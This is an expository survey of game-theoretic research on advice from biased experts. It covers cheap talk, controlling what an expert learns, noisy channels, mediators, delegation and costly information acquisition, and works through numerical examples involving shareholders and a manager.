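Often nobody can dictate what an expert learns, but the expert can publicly choose how to investigate. Lyu and Suen study an expert who commits to an experiment that everyone can see, privately observes the result, and then gives advice that nobody can check. Their examples are think tanks that study policies they already favour, and banks that base advice to clients on the work of their research departments. Their model has two possible states and a finite number of actions, and the expert's payoff can depend on the state and the action in any way.

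Learning more helps the expert choose what to recommend but can make it less credible. In one model, an expert who can commit to an experiment can achieve everything that a fully informed expert can, and sometimes more. With the uniform state and squared losses, the two parties' expected losses always differ by b², where b is the expert's bias, so the expert would choose the same experiment as the decision-maker.

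Lyu and Suen find that communication between an expert and a decision-maker depends more on how the payoffs from each action change with the state than on whether the two agree about which actions are best. Suppose the state is either a boom or a slump, and that the decision-maker gains more from action A relative to action B in a boom than in a slump, while the expert gains less. The decision-maker will choose A over B only after a message that makes a boom seem more likely. But an expert who was willing to recommend A when a boom was likely would be even keener to recommend it when a slump was likely. So the advice can't convey anything, even if the two parties rank all the actions in the same order in one of the states.

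Lyu and Suen also consider an expert whose ranking of the actions is the same in both states. Such an expert can convey information only if its ranking differs from the decision-maker's ranking in a boom and also from the decision-maker's ranking in a slump. Take an investor who can buy shares, buy bonds or keep cash, with these payoffs:

| Action | Investor, boom | Investor, slump | Broker, either state |
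|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Bonds | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cash | ½ | ½ | 0 |

If the two states are equally likely and the investor learns nothing, they keep the cash, which is the worst outcome for the broker. Suppose the broker's experiment always gives "boom likely" in a boom, and gives it a third of the time in a slump. After that result the chance of a boom is 3/4, and the investor is indifferent between shares and cash. If the investor then buys shares half the time, the broker's expected payoff is 1. After the other result the investor knows there is a slump and buys bonds, which also gives the broker 1, so the broker has no reason to lie. The investor's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

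If the broker instead preferred shares to cash and cash to bonds, its ranking would match the investor's in a boom. The more likely the investor thought a boom was, the better the broker would like the investor's choice. The broker would therefore always claim that a boom was likely, and the investor would ignore the claim.

### Choosing an adviser instead of a survey

A political leader usually can't control what an adviser learns, but may be able to choose between advisers of different ability. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, study a leader who wants policy to match the state of the world and an adviser who prefers policy closer to the status quo. One of their examples is an ambassador who knows a great deal about corruption in a foreign country and suspects that the president's staff want to use the information against a political rival.

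In this model, unlike in cheap talk, the adviser can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Denisenko and colleagues chose this setting partly because, in their model, advisers who could falsify evidence would convey as little as possible, whatever their competence. They also point out that distorting an agency's internal reports carries legal risks.

The state follows a normal distribution with mean 0, the status quo, and variance 1. The adviser sees the state with random error, which is smaller for a more competent adviser, and decides whether to show the leader this evidence. The leader wants policy to equal the state, while the adviser wants it to equal only a fraction 1 − c of the state, where c measures how conservative the adviser is. The adviser also receives a reward for providing evidence.

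If the adviser's best estimate of the state is e, showing the evidence moves policy to e, which overshoots the adviser's ideal by c times e. Staying silent leaves policy at the status quo of 0, which falls short of that ideal by (1 − c) times e. When c is at most 1/2, the adviser always shows the evidence. When c is greater, the adviser shows it only if e is close enough to 0 for the reward to make up for the change in policy.

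A more competent adviser is more likely to have an estimate far from 0, because a less competent adviser's estimates rely more on the prior average. The more competent adviser therefore stays silent more often. Suppose c is 0.75 and the reward is 0.5, so that the adviser shows the evidence only when the estimate is within 1 of the status quo. An adviser who sees the state exactly shows the evidence 68 per cent of the time, and the leader's expected loss is 0.80, compared with 1 without advice. An adviser whose errors are as variable as the state shows the evidence 84 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.79. The leader does slightly better with the less competent adviser, even though that adviser's evidence removes only half of the uncertainty.

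The leader could instead require the adviser to disclose all evidence. Denisenko and colleagues find that this helps when the adviser already has the information, and helps more when the adviser is competent. But when the adviser can choose whether to gather information, a competent one may respond to the requirement by gathering none. They conclude that in that case the leader should require disclosure only from relatively incompetent advisers.

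### What the designs depend on

The surveys that the shareholders can design differ in how well they work and in what the manager must not know.

| Design | Expected loss at b = 0.1 | Largest bias at which it works | What the manager must not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bands | 0.0033 | 0.1 | Where in the band the state lies |
| Falling cutoffs | 0.0013 | Just under 1/4 | The results of later tests |
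| Two stages | 0 | 1/4 | Which state in the pair is the true one |
| Secret bands | Under 0.0001 | No limit | Which figures the survey can produce |

The limit of 0.1 applies to exactly five bands, and the cutoffs also have to change with the bias. The shareholders need to know only that the bias is at most 1/4 to use the two-stage survey, and only its direction to use the secret bands. Direction matters because investing nothing would not punish a manager who wanted to invest less than the shareholders did.

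All four designs require that the manager can't look any further. Lyu and Suen build this commitment into their model by assuming that the expert learns only what the announced experiment reveals.

The shareholders may also need to commit to a schedule of tests, because after hearing one report they may want to change the next test. Ivanov shows that if the tests don't depend on earlier reports, the expert can enforce the schedule by giving no useful advice after the decision-maker departs from it. This works only if the expert can see which test the decision-maker has chosen.

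Finally, the shareholders must know what the manager knows from other sources. In the first three designs, a manager with a little extra information can begin to lie while its reports look exactly like honest ones. With the secret bands, extra information about the state doesn't matter, but a manager who has seen the list of possible figures can lie without being caught.

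## Would noise, a mediator or delegation work better than limiting what the expert knows?

Shareholders can't always control what their manager learns, because the manager may already have the detailed survey or may need it to run the company. The shareholders can still change how the advice reaches them, or let the manager decide.

### A message that may not arrive

Roger Myerson pointed out in 1991 that an unreliable channel can carry information that a reliable one cannot. His example, which Blume and colleagues believe is the first discussion of the idea, has two states, three actions and a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The payoffs below are one way to complete the example. A village headman knows whether the harvest is good or has failed, which are equally likely. A relief agency must decide how much grain to send.

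| Harvest | Shipment | Headman | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Full | 4 | 4 |
| Failed | Half | 1 | 3 |
| Failed | None | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Full | 1 | 0 |
| Good | Half | 3 | 3 |
| Good | None | 0 | 4 |

After a good harvest, the headman would like half a shipment, because a full one would drive down the price of the village's own crop. But he would rather have a full shipment than none.

Suppose first that messages always arrive. If the agency believed the headman, it would send a full shipment after a failure and nothing after a good harvest. A headman with a good harvest would get 0 for telling the truth and 1 for claiming a failure, so he would lie. The agency therefore ignores him and sends half a shipment every time, which gives it 3.

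Suppose the headman can communicate only by pigeon, and releases it only when the harvest has failed. If the pigeon arrives, the agency sends a full shipment. If it doesn't, there is a one-in-three chance that the harvest failed and the pigeon went astray. The agency then expects 3 from half a shipment and 2.67 from sending nothing, so it sends half. A headman with a good harvest wants half a shipment most, so he has no reason to release the pigeon. The agency's expected payoff rises from 3 to 3.25 and the headman's from 2 to 2.75.

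The scheme works because the agency can't be sure from silence that the harvest was good. If the pigeon arrived more than two-thirds of the time, the agency would respond to silence by sending nothing, and a headman with a good harvest would start releasing pigeons too.

### Noise on a continuous scale

Blume and colleagues show that noise can also help in the standard model. If b = 0.1 and one report in 126 fails to arrive, the manager says nothing when the state is below 0.04, "medium" when it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and "high" when it is above 0.32.

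When the shareholders hear nothing, the state is usually below 0.04, but about one time in six a report from a higher state has gone missing. Their best estimate is therefore 0.10 rather than 0.02. They invest 0.18 after "medium" and 0.66 after "high". When the state is 0.04, the manager wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.10 and 0.18. When the state is 0.32, the manager wants 0.42, which is halfway between 0.18 and 0.66. The manager therefore has no reason to depart from the code.

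With a reliable channel, silence would lead to an investment of 0.02, and a manager in state 0.04 would much rather say "medium". Noise raises the investment that follows silence, which makes silence more attractive to a manager who wants high investment. The two lowest investments are now only 0.08 apart, but with a reliable channel they would have to be at least 0.2 apart.

The finer division would by itself reduce the shareholders' loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. The missing reports raise it to 0.0285, and the shareholders' inability to tell a missing report from a deliberate silence raises it further to 0.0300. Overall, the loss falls by less than 3 per cent.

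In the version that Blume and colleagues analyse, a faulty channel replaces the message with one drawn at random from all possible messages. The manager uses almost the whole vocabulary for the lowest states and reserves a single phrase for each of the other two intervals. An error almost never produces a reserved phrase, so the shareholders can trust those phrases completely. If all three intervals used many messages, the shareholders would have to doubt every report and would move all their responses towards the middle. Putting the doubt in the lowest interval does the least harm because that interval contains only 4 per cent of the states, and a higher response there keeps the manager honest.

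A small enough amount of noise improves on plain cheap talk at every bias below 1/2 except 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, the values of 1/(2N²) for whole numbers N above 1. The gain is largest at high biases. At biases between 1/4 and 1/2, a fully informed manager conveys nothing through a reliable channel and no single survey helps, but noise does. At b = 0.3, if about 13 per cent of reports go missing, the loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.07. Survey errors can't do this because they affect what the manager knows before it speaks, while channel errors affect only what the shareholders can conclude from silence.

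Nobody has to set the error rate precisely. Blume and colleagues find that if some messages are more reliable than others, the manager can pick messages with nearly the right error rate, bringing the loss arbitrarily close to the lowest that noise can achieve.

### A meeting that may fail

Krishna and Morgan (2004) showed that the two parties can create useful uncertainty themselves by talking more than once. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) sketch the construction in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*. With b = 0.1, it works as follows.

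The manager first says whether the state is above or below 0.2. At the same moment, the manager and the shareholders each name a number from 1 to 9 at random. They add the two numbers and divide by 9, and the talks end if the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Neither side can change the odds as long as the other picks at random.

If the manager said "below", the shareholders invest 0.1 whatever the numbers were. If the manager said "above" and the talks have ended, they invest 0.6. If the talks continue, the manager says whether the state is above 0.4, and the shareholders invest 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't.

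In state 0.2 the manager wants 0.3. Saying "below" leads to 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 five times in nine and to 0.6 four times in nine, which is also an expected loss of 0.04, so the manager is indifferent. In any lower state the manager prefers "below". Without the risk of failure, a manager in state 0.15, who wants 0.25, would say "above" and get 0.3. This risk deters the manager because of risk aversion, since squared losses penalize an occasional large miss heavily. Blume and colleagues point out that noise can help even when the loss is proportional to the size of the miss.

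The shareholders' expected loss is again 0.0300. But the scheme requires them to stop talking when the meeting fails. At that point they know only that the state is above 0.2, and one more answer from the manager would cut their expected loss from 0.0533 to 0.0233. If the manager expects them to ask again, it will say "above" too often.

### The limit on what a mediator can do

The noise and the meeting lead to the same loss because both reach the lowest loss possible under any arrangement of this kind. Goltsman and colleagues prove this limit by considering a mediator, a neutral party who takes the manager's report and makes a recommendation by a rule both sides know. The shareholders are free to ignore the recommendation. A mediator can copy the effect of any noisy channel or finite conversation, so neither can do better than the best mediator.

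The limit follows from a short calculation. Let D be the shareholders' expected loss and ℓ the manager's expected loss in state 0. Suppose that the rule gives the manager no reason to lie. When the state s rises slightly, the manager's loss changes at the rate 2(s + b − y), where y is the average action in that state. The accompanying change in its report has no further effect, because the honest report was already the best one. Adding up these changes from state 0, and averaging over all states, gives the manager's average loss:

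ℓ + b − 2/3 + 2E

Here E is the average of the action multiplied by the state, and the calculation uses the fact that the average action is 1/2. The shareholders follow a recommendation only if it equals the average state when they receive it. In that case E is equal to 1/3 − D, so the manager's average loss is ℓ + b − 2D. It is also equal to D + b², as in any equilibrium in which the shareholders choose the action. Setting the two equal gives

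D = [b(1 − b) + ℓ]/3

The manager's loss in state 0 can't be negative, so the shareholders' loss can't be below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0300 for b = 0.1. In plain cheap talk, a manager in state 0 gets 0.15 when it wants 0.1, so its loss ℓ is 0.0025 and the shareholders' loss D is 0.0308, as before. With the noise or the meeting, it gets 0.1, so ℓ is zero and D equals the lower limit. At b = 1/2 the limit reaches 1/12, the loss without advice, so a mediator can no longer help.

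The five-band survey gets far below this limit because a manager who can't see the exact state can't respond to small changes in it, so the calculation behind the limit doesn't apply.

Goltsman and colleagues also show that the best mediator must sometimes recommend at random. A mediator who only summarised the report would add nothing, because the manager could do that alone. One of the best rules has the same effect as the noisy channel. With b = 0.1, the mediator recommends 0.10 with probability 1/126 whatever the report says, and otherwise recommends 0.10, 0.18 or 0.66 depending on the interval reported. Two rounds of conversation can do as well as the best mediator when the bias is at most 1/8, but no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2.

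Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, calculate how much worse plain cheap talk does than the best mediator. With N intervals, the difference is (2N²b − 1)²/(12N²), which is 0.0008 at b = 0.1 and largest at b = 1/4, where it is 0.0208.

They also study another way to help a fully informed expert say more. In their model the bias depends on something neither side knows, such as future demand, because a manager wants to expand most when demand is strong. The shareholders can commission a public study of demand, which changes how large both sides expect the bias to be. With a mediator, the study should reveal everything. Under plain cheap talk a vaguer study is often better, and the best one never leaves the manager in a position where a slightly larger expected bias would mean one fewer usable message. In the cases they compute where it helps to be vague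 about both strong and weak demand, doing so reduces the shareholders' loss by at most about a tenth.

Mediators can do more in games with only a few actions. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of a chief operations officer who must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and chooses whether to invest in it, preferring to invest only if it is viable but caring more about keeping it open. If the officer can see the investment, the manager makes the same choice whether or not the branch is viable, and the officer makes the right decision only 2/3 of the time.

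Suppose instead that only a neutral middle manager sees the investment. The middle manager reports "fine" if the branch manager invested, and otherwise reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. The manager of a failing branch is willing not to invest, because the branch still has an even chance of staying open. The officer closes half of the failing branches and none of the viable ones, and is right 5/6 of the time. Whitmeyer proves that, with two possible decisions and a decision-maker who cares about the message only for its information, blurring the message in a well-chosen way works as well as a binding promise about how to respond to each message. The shareholders choose from a whole scale of actions, and a binding promise helps them much more.

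Results for other games suggest that mediators help fairly often. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) shows that in some games with more than two actions, both sides gain from a trusted mediator even if they could otherwise talk for as many rounds as they liked. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) gives a general test for when a mediator improves on cheap talk. Its proof uses a mediator who randomises between equilibria that are better and worse for the expert, so the risk of ending up in the worse one deters the expert from lying to reach the better one. The failed meeting plays the same role in Krishna and Morgan's scheme.

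### Letting the manager decide

The limit of b(1 − b)/3 applies only if the shareholders choose the action themselves. If they let the manager choose freely, the manager will invest the state plus b, and the shareholders will lose exactly b² in every state. With b = 0.1 this loss is 0.0100, a third of the loss with the best mediator.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decision-maker prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform example, cheap talk with two intervals gives a loss of 1/48 + b², which is always higher than the loss of b² from delegation. More intervals don't change this, because the term that depends on the bias grows with their number. So the shareholders do better to delegate whenever the manager's advice would convey any information. Delegation remains better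 than no advice until b reaches about 0.29, but the best mediator does better than delegation once b exceeds 1/4.

The shareholders can improve on free delegation by setting a maximum. A manager who may invest anything up to 0.9 gets its ideal action in states up to 0.8, and the shareholders lose 0.01 in each of them. In higher states it invests 0.9, which is at most 0.1 away from the state in either direction, and the average loss is 0.2²/12, or 0.0033. The total is

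0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087

or b² − 4b³/3 in general. The best cap is 1 − b, because it equals the average of the states in which the cap binds. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no binding rule does better, even one that chooses actions at random.

Dessein also finds that it can be best to delegate to an intermediary, who then takes advice from the expert. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.3. If the shareholders delegate freely to the manager, they lose 0.09, which is worse than deciding without advice. They could instead delegate to someone whose bias is 0.15. The manager's bias relative to that intermediary is also 0.15, so the manager can convey which of two intervals the true state lies in. The shareholders then lose 0.0433 from the vagueness of the advice and 0.0225 from the intermediary's own bias, a total of 0.0658. The working-paper version, *Authority and Communication in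 Organizations* (2000), describes the intermediary as limiting the loss of control while preserving enough communication.

Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because a manager who needs approval will again choose proposals partly for what they reveal.

Deimen and Szalay describe a case in which delegation and communication lead to the same result. One division of an organisation advises another by honestly reporting its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other division accepts the advice. The informed division therefore gets the decision it wants, whoever has formal authority.

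Dessein's comparison assumes a perfectly informed expert. Ivanov shows that if the decision-maker can limit the precision of the expert's information, communication is better than delegating to a perfectly informed expert, as long as their preferences are not too far apart. With b = 0.1, the decision-maker's expected loss is 0.0033 under the five-band survey, compared with 0.0087 under delegation with the best cap.

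The shareholders could also combine informational control with delegation. Ivanov finds that the two can be complements or substitutes, depending on whether the decision-maker can restrict the expert's choice of actions. In the example, the shareholders lose 0.0133 if the manager knows only the band and can invest freely, which is more than they lose if a fully informed manager has the same freedom. Their loss falls to about 0.0025, lower than with either method alone, if the manager learns which of seven equal bands contains the state and must pick from seven permitted investments, each 0.029 above the middle of its band. Setting the investments slightly above the middle keeps the manager from choosing the next one up, even though the bands are too narrow for honest advice.

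### Limiting the number of messages

Organisations often restrict how experts report rather than what they know. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, mention credit ratings, hygiene scores and the grades that banks give to loans. They cite a 1998 survey in which the fifty largest US banks had a median of five grades for loans that pass.

A five-point scale for the manager's report does not have the same effect as a five-band survey, because a manager who knows the exact state will still push borderline cases up. The shareholders therefore learn no more than from plain cheap talk. In the standard model, a limit on messages can't create a better equilibrium, because the parties could always agree to use only a few messages. The limit does no harm if the scale has at least as many grades as the manager would use without it.

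Aybas and Turkel study an expert who commits in advance to a rule for turning findings into messages, and so can't shade a grade after seeing the evidence. A manager bound to report the correct fifth of the scale would reduce the shareholders' loss to 0.0033, however much the manager knew. Having fewer messages can only hurt this kind of expert, and the harm shrinks quickly as messages are added. They prove that going from k messages to k + 1 raises the expert's payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A fourth message can at most double the payoff, and a twelfth can add at most a fifth.

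### What each method asks, and what happens if the bias is wrong

The table compares the methods for a bias of 0.1. The third column shows the loss if the shareholders set up each method for that bias but the true bias is 0.15. With noise, one report in 126 still goes missing in that case.

| Method | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss if b is really 0.15 | What the shareholders must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | Nothing |
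| Plain cheap talk | 0.0308 | 0.0433 | Nothing |
| Best noise or mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0428 | Never check back with the manager |
| Free delegation | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | Accept whatever the manager decides |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0183 | Accept any decision up to the cap |
| Five bands | 0.0033 | 0.0233 | Control what the manager can learn |

Misjudging the bias does little harm when the shareholders rely on noise. At a true bias of 1/8, where noise can't help at all, losing one report in 126 raises their loss by only about 0.0001. But noise also helps little at moderate biases, and I doubt that anyone would build a faulty channel for a 3 per cent improvement. A mediator makes more sense when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2 and the shareholders can neither delegate nor control what the manager knows.

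Delegation gets worse gradually as the bias grows, and the shareholders can use it without knowing the bias, as long as they are confident that it is moderate. But they must be able to leave the decision alone. The manager's choice reveals the state, and the shareholders would then like to cut the investment by 0.1. If the manager expects that cut, the shareholders are back to discounting biased advice.

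The five-band survey's loss jumps to 0.0233 as soon as the bias exceeds 0.1, and at a bias of 0.15 the survey does worse than either form of delegation. Shareholders who are unsure of the bias can choose a coarser survey. Three equal bands work for any bias up to 1/6 and lose 0.0093, which is about half the loss with the capped manager at a bias of 0.15 and only slightly more at 0.1. If the bias is likely to be below about 0.06, free delegation beats the five bands.

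The manager prefers the five-band survey to plain cheap talk, but would rather make the decision itself. Its expected loss is 0.0133 under the survey, 0.0027 under delegation with a cap, and zero under free delegation. Shareholders who propose to limit what their manager knows should therefore expect it to argue for more authority instead.

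## Do biased experts left to themselves learn too much or too little?

Managers, doctors and consultants mostly decide for themselves what to look into, and they put in the effort themselves. A biased expert might do too little research, because the decision-maker will partly discount the findings, or might do too much. The natural comparison is with the research that the decision-maker would do herself if it took her the same effort.

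### Open and covert learning

Learning is open if the decision-maker can see how much the expert has learned, or by what method, but not what the expert found. It is covert if she can see neither the amount nor the method. For example, shareholders face open learning if they approve a survey before the manager runs it, and covert learning if they hear only the manager's conclusion.

The five-band survey works only while the shareholders are confident that the manager knows only which band the survey reported, as they can be if they approved the survey themselves. If the manager can secretly commission a different survey at the same price, the manager's advice is again limited to two messages.

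### An expert who may not know

Austen-Smith (1994), in *Strategic Transmission of Costly Information*, studied an expert who can either learn the state exactly, at a cost, or stay ignorant. As Frug describes the model, only the expert knows what learning would cost. An expert who has learned the state can prove that it has, but it can also pretend to know nothing, because an ignorant expert has no way to prove its ignorance. Austen-Smith found that informative advice is possible at larger biases in this model than when the decision-maker is sure that the expert is informed.

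In the running example with a bias of 0.3, a manager known to be informed conveys nothing. Suppose instead that learning is easy for half of all managers and prohibitively hard for the rest. Those who can learn easily learn the state, then claim to know nothing if it is below 0.22 and prove that they have done the research if it is above 0.22.

Most managers who say "I don't know" really don't, so shareholders who hear this invest 0.43. When they see proof of research, they invest 0.61. A manager in state 0.22 wants 0.52, halfway between the two, and is therefore indifferent between them, so the rule holds. The shareholders' expected loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0756. Managers who really don't know play the same role here as lost messages in a noisy channel.

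Learning also helps the manager avoid the low response to "I don't know". Hidir's *Information Acquisition and Credibility in Cheap Talk* examines a related motive, which is that visible research can make an expert more credible as well as better informed when the decision-maker is unsure how biased the expert is.

### Why pay for knowledge you won't pass on?

Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, gives the expert much more freedom. The expert can sort the states into any finite set of categories, finer sorting costs more, and the decision-maker doesn't see which sorting the expert chose. Pei proves that the expert then tells the decision-maker everything it has learned, however far apart their interests are.

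An expert that chooses one way of sorting cases, without randomizing, never learns to tell two categories apart if it would be willing to send the same message in both. It could instead merge them beforehand, send that message in either case, and lead the decision-maker to the same action. The merged sorting takes less effort to learn, and the decision-maker's responses stay the same because she can't see the change. The result may fail if the expert picks its research at random, because the decision-maker may then be unsure what its messages mean.

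The argument fails if the decision-maker can see how much the expert has learned, because she may respond differently to an expert who has learned less. The expert may then go to the trouble of learning things it can't fully share, just so that she keeps listening.

Kreutzkamp (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for efficient equilibria with costly learning, in which the expert generally reveals everything it learned. She finds that overlapping signals, like those in the four-signal survey, can do better than unbroken bands here too.

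An expert who shares everything may still have learned too much or too little. Pei works this out for the uniform state and squared losses, assuming that sorting the possible states into groups costs a fixed multiple of the loss it would remove for someone who acted on the result herself. A decision-maker doing her own research would learn as much as she could if that multiple were below 1 and nothing if it were above 1, but an expert with a bias of 0.1 behaves quite differently.

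| Price of information | Decision-maker alone would learn | Expert learns and reports | Decision-maker's loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Everything | Whether the state is above 0.30 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 | Everything | Whether it is above 0.23 | 0.0386 |
| 0.6 to 1 | Everything | Nothing | 0.0833 |
| 1 to 1.4 | Nothing | Nothing | 0.0833 |
| 1.8 | Nothing | Whether it is above 0.75 | 0.0365 |

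When the price of information is low, the expert learns too little. Even when information is almost free, the expert does no better than a fully informed one, because nobody can see it choose to know less. As the price rises, the expert moves its border further from the middle, because an uneven split removes less of the loss and so costs less.

In the last row the manager learns too much. The shareholders expect the manager to know whether the state is above 0.75, and they invest 0.875 if told it is and 0.375 if told it isn't. Neither amount is close to the 0.6 that a manager who had learned nothing would want. Doing the research gives the manager an expected loss of 0.131, including its cost, compared with 0.134 from guessing. The loss would be only 0.093 if the shareholders expected no research and ignored the manager's advice. That is also an equilibrium, so the extra learning depends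 on what the shareholders expect.

The expert's high message is now also the precise one, whereas a fully informed expert is vaguest about high states. The manager would like to call more states high, but moving the border towards the middle would cost too much. No informative equilibrium exists at prices above 2.

### The threat to stop listening

Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011) show in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* that experts can over-invest in information at ordinary costs too. In their model, the expert runs trials that each succeed with a probability equal to the state. For example, the state could be the share of customers who would buy a new product, and each trial could be an interview with one customer picked at random.

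After k customers out of n have said yes, the best estimate of the state is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The possible estimates are 1/(n + 2) apart, and a manager with bias b can report the count honestly only if they are at least 2b apart. A manager with a bias of 0.1 can therefore report the exact count honestly only if there were at most three interviews. With honest reports, the decision-maker's expected loss is 1/(6(n + 2)).

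Suppose each interview costs 0.015. Shareholders doing their own research would stop after one, because the second would reduce their loss by only 0.0139. If the manager does the interviews openly, the shareholders can get three by listening only if the manager has interviewed at least three customers. With three interviews, the manager loses 0.0333 from the remaining uncertainty, 0.01 from the bias and 0.045 from the cost, a total of 0.0883. A manager who does none and is ignored loses 0.0933. So the manager does three, and the shareholders lose 0.0333 instead of the 0.0556 they would lose after one interview of their own.

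This threat is credible because babbling is always an equilibrium. Argenziano and colleagues find it natural that a visible departure from the agreed research would destroy trust. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the shareholders, who would gain by hearing the result if the manager had done one interview and was ready to report it honestly. If the two sides could talk things over, they would probably agree to an honest report instead.

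Without the threat, the manager in this example no longer over-invests, but the shareholders are still better off taking the manager's advice. The manager would do one interview, as the shareholders would have, and report it honestly. The shareholders' loss would be 0.0556, and the manager would pay for the interview. If they delegated the decision, the manager would still do one interview but would bias the decision, raising their loss to 0.0656. Argenziano and colleagues prove that advice beats both delegation and the decision-maker's own research whenever the bias is small enough relative to the cost of a trial. This differs from Dessein's finding in favour of delegation because Dessein took the expert's knowledge as given.

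If the interviews are covert, the shareholders can't punish a manager who does too few, but their expectations can still lead it to do more. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the shareholders expect two interviews, so they respond with 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A manager who did only one would estimate the state at 1/3 or 2/3, and the three responses fit those estimates badly. Skipping the second interview would save it 0.015 but add 0.019 to its loss from the shareholders' action, so it does two, one more than the shareholders would have done themselves. At a bias of 0.1, a manager who has done one interview wants a response of 0.43 or 0.77. Those are close enough to 0.5 and 0.75 that it skips the second interview, even though the shareholders expect it.

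### What the expert chooses to look into

An expert can also research the wrong questions. Deimen and Szalay (2016), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, study an expert who can investigate two related matters: the action best for the decision-maker and the action best for the expert. All research costs the same, and the decision-maker sees what the expert looked into but not what the expert found.

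Suppose the best investment for the company and the best investment for the manager's career each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. If the shareholders delegate the decision, the manager researches which investment is best for their own career and makes it. The average squared gap between the two investments is 1, so the shareholders lose as much as they would with no information.

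Suppose that the manager reports to the shareholders, who decide. If the manager researched only its own ideal, the shareholders would know that its findings were half as relevant to them and would halve every figure it reported. The manager would exaggerate to compensate, and its advice would become vague. If the manager instead learned only the average of the two ideals, that average would be the best estimate of both. The manager and the shareholders would then want the same action, and each would have an expected loss of 0.25.

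In Deimen and Szalay's model, the expert chooses how precisely to study each matter. When the expert only gives advice, the loss in communication from selfish research exactly cancels its extra value to the expert. Balanced research is therefore an equilibrium, and the bias disappears. Under delegation, nothing offsets the incentive to do selfish research. The result under communication holds only because the decision-maker can see what the expert studied and adjust how much she discounts the advice.

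The exact cancellation depends on Deimen and Szalay's statistical assumptions, though they argue that the result holds whenever the loss from communication is at least as large as the gain from selfish research. In their 2016 abstract, they write that the decision-maker "unambiguously prefers to communicate". Their 2018 revision identifies the communication problems in which the expert chooses balanced research and claims the advantage over delegation only for those.

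### Learning one step at a time

Frug (2015), in *Strategic Gradual Learning and Information Transmission*, shows that covert learning can also help when it takes time. A patient is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and should spend 0, 1 or 2 on treatment, respectively. The doctor agrees about healthy patients but wants ill patients to spend 1 more than they should. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis can credibly say only whether the patient is ill, because she would otherwise call every illness severe.

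Suppose instead that the doctor starts out ignorant and has two free tests, one for the severe illness and one for the mild illness. Each takes a day, and the patient can't see which tests she runs. The patient believes a report of severe illness only if it comes on the first day. Her best strategy is to test for the severe illness first and report it at once if she finds it. If the test is negative, the patient is either healthy or mildly ill. Claiming a severe illness at that point would give her an expected loss of 2, because a healthy patient might be treated. Waiting for the second test and reporting honestly gives her an expected loss of 0.5, so she does that and the patient learns the exact diagnosis.

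Testing for the mild illness first would let the doctor exaggerate it on the first day. But she would then find out about a severe illness too late to report it, and her expected loss over all three cases would double, from 2/3 to 4/3. Nobody needs the answer quickly, but the doctor has to choose what to learn first because the patient won't believe late claims of severe illness. Frug calls this "strategic pressure".

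The doctor's full diagnosis is credible only because her tests are limited. If she also had a quick test for whether the patient was ill at all, she would run it first and report every illness as severe. Frug proves that an expert who can test any cutoff, one at a time, conveys no more than a fully informed expert. The falling cutoffs in Ivanov's procedure worked because the decision-maker set them. An expert who sets the cutoffs will secretly move each one slightly in its own favour.

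On an ordinary scale with no special healthy state, an expert who learns gradually can still reveal much about high states. With fifty equally likely states and a bias of 2, a fully informed expert sorts them into four groups, with the top 22 in one group. An expert who checks states one at a time can reveal the exact state whenever it is 20 or higher.

### An adviser who thinks the decision-maker is wrong

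So far the expert's bias has been an obstacle that research has to overcome. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) ask whether disagreement might itself be a reason to do research. Their adviser wants the same thing as the decision-maker but disagrees about what the facts are likely to be. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence and can hide but not falsify what it finds, so this is not cheap talk.

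Suppose the decision-maker thinks the state has an average of 0, the adviser thinks it has an average of 1, and both think it has a variance of 1. Evidence equals the state plus an error that also has a variance of 1, so each of them moves halfway from their initial estimate to the evidence.

Without evidence the decision-maker chooses 0, and the adviser expects a loss of 2. If the adviser finds evidence and shows it to her, its expected loss falls to 0.75, a gain of 1.25. An adviser who agreed with her would gain only 0.5. The adviser who disagrees gains more because it expects the evidence to bring her closer to its own opinion. An adviser who shares her opinion but wants the action to be 1 higher also gains only 0.5, because it doesn't expect the evidence to move her in its favour.

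The drawback of disagreement is that the adviser hides some of what it finds. If the evidence is −1, showing it would move the decision-maker to −0.5, but the adviser now thinks 0 is right, so it prefers to say nothing. The decision-maker knows this and treats silence as a sign that the adviser found something it wants to hide, so she moves away from its opinion. Che and Kartik call this a prejudicial effect. It gives the adviser a second reason to look for evidence, since only solid findings can avoid the suspicion. This reason also applies to an adviser who differs only in what it wants.

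Che and Kartik prove that a decision-maker choosing among equally able advisers should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. A slight disagreement gives the adviser a useful motive to persuade her while leading them to hide almost nothing. They find no such guarantee for a slight difference in aims. A difference in aims can help when it points the same way as the difference of opinion, because advisers have more reason to look for facts they expect to support what they want.

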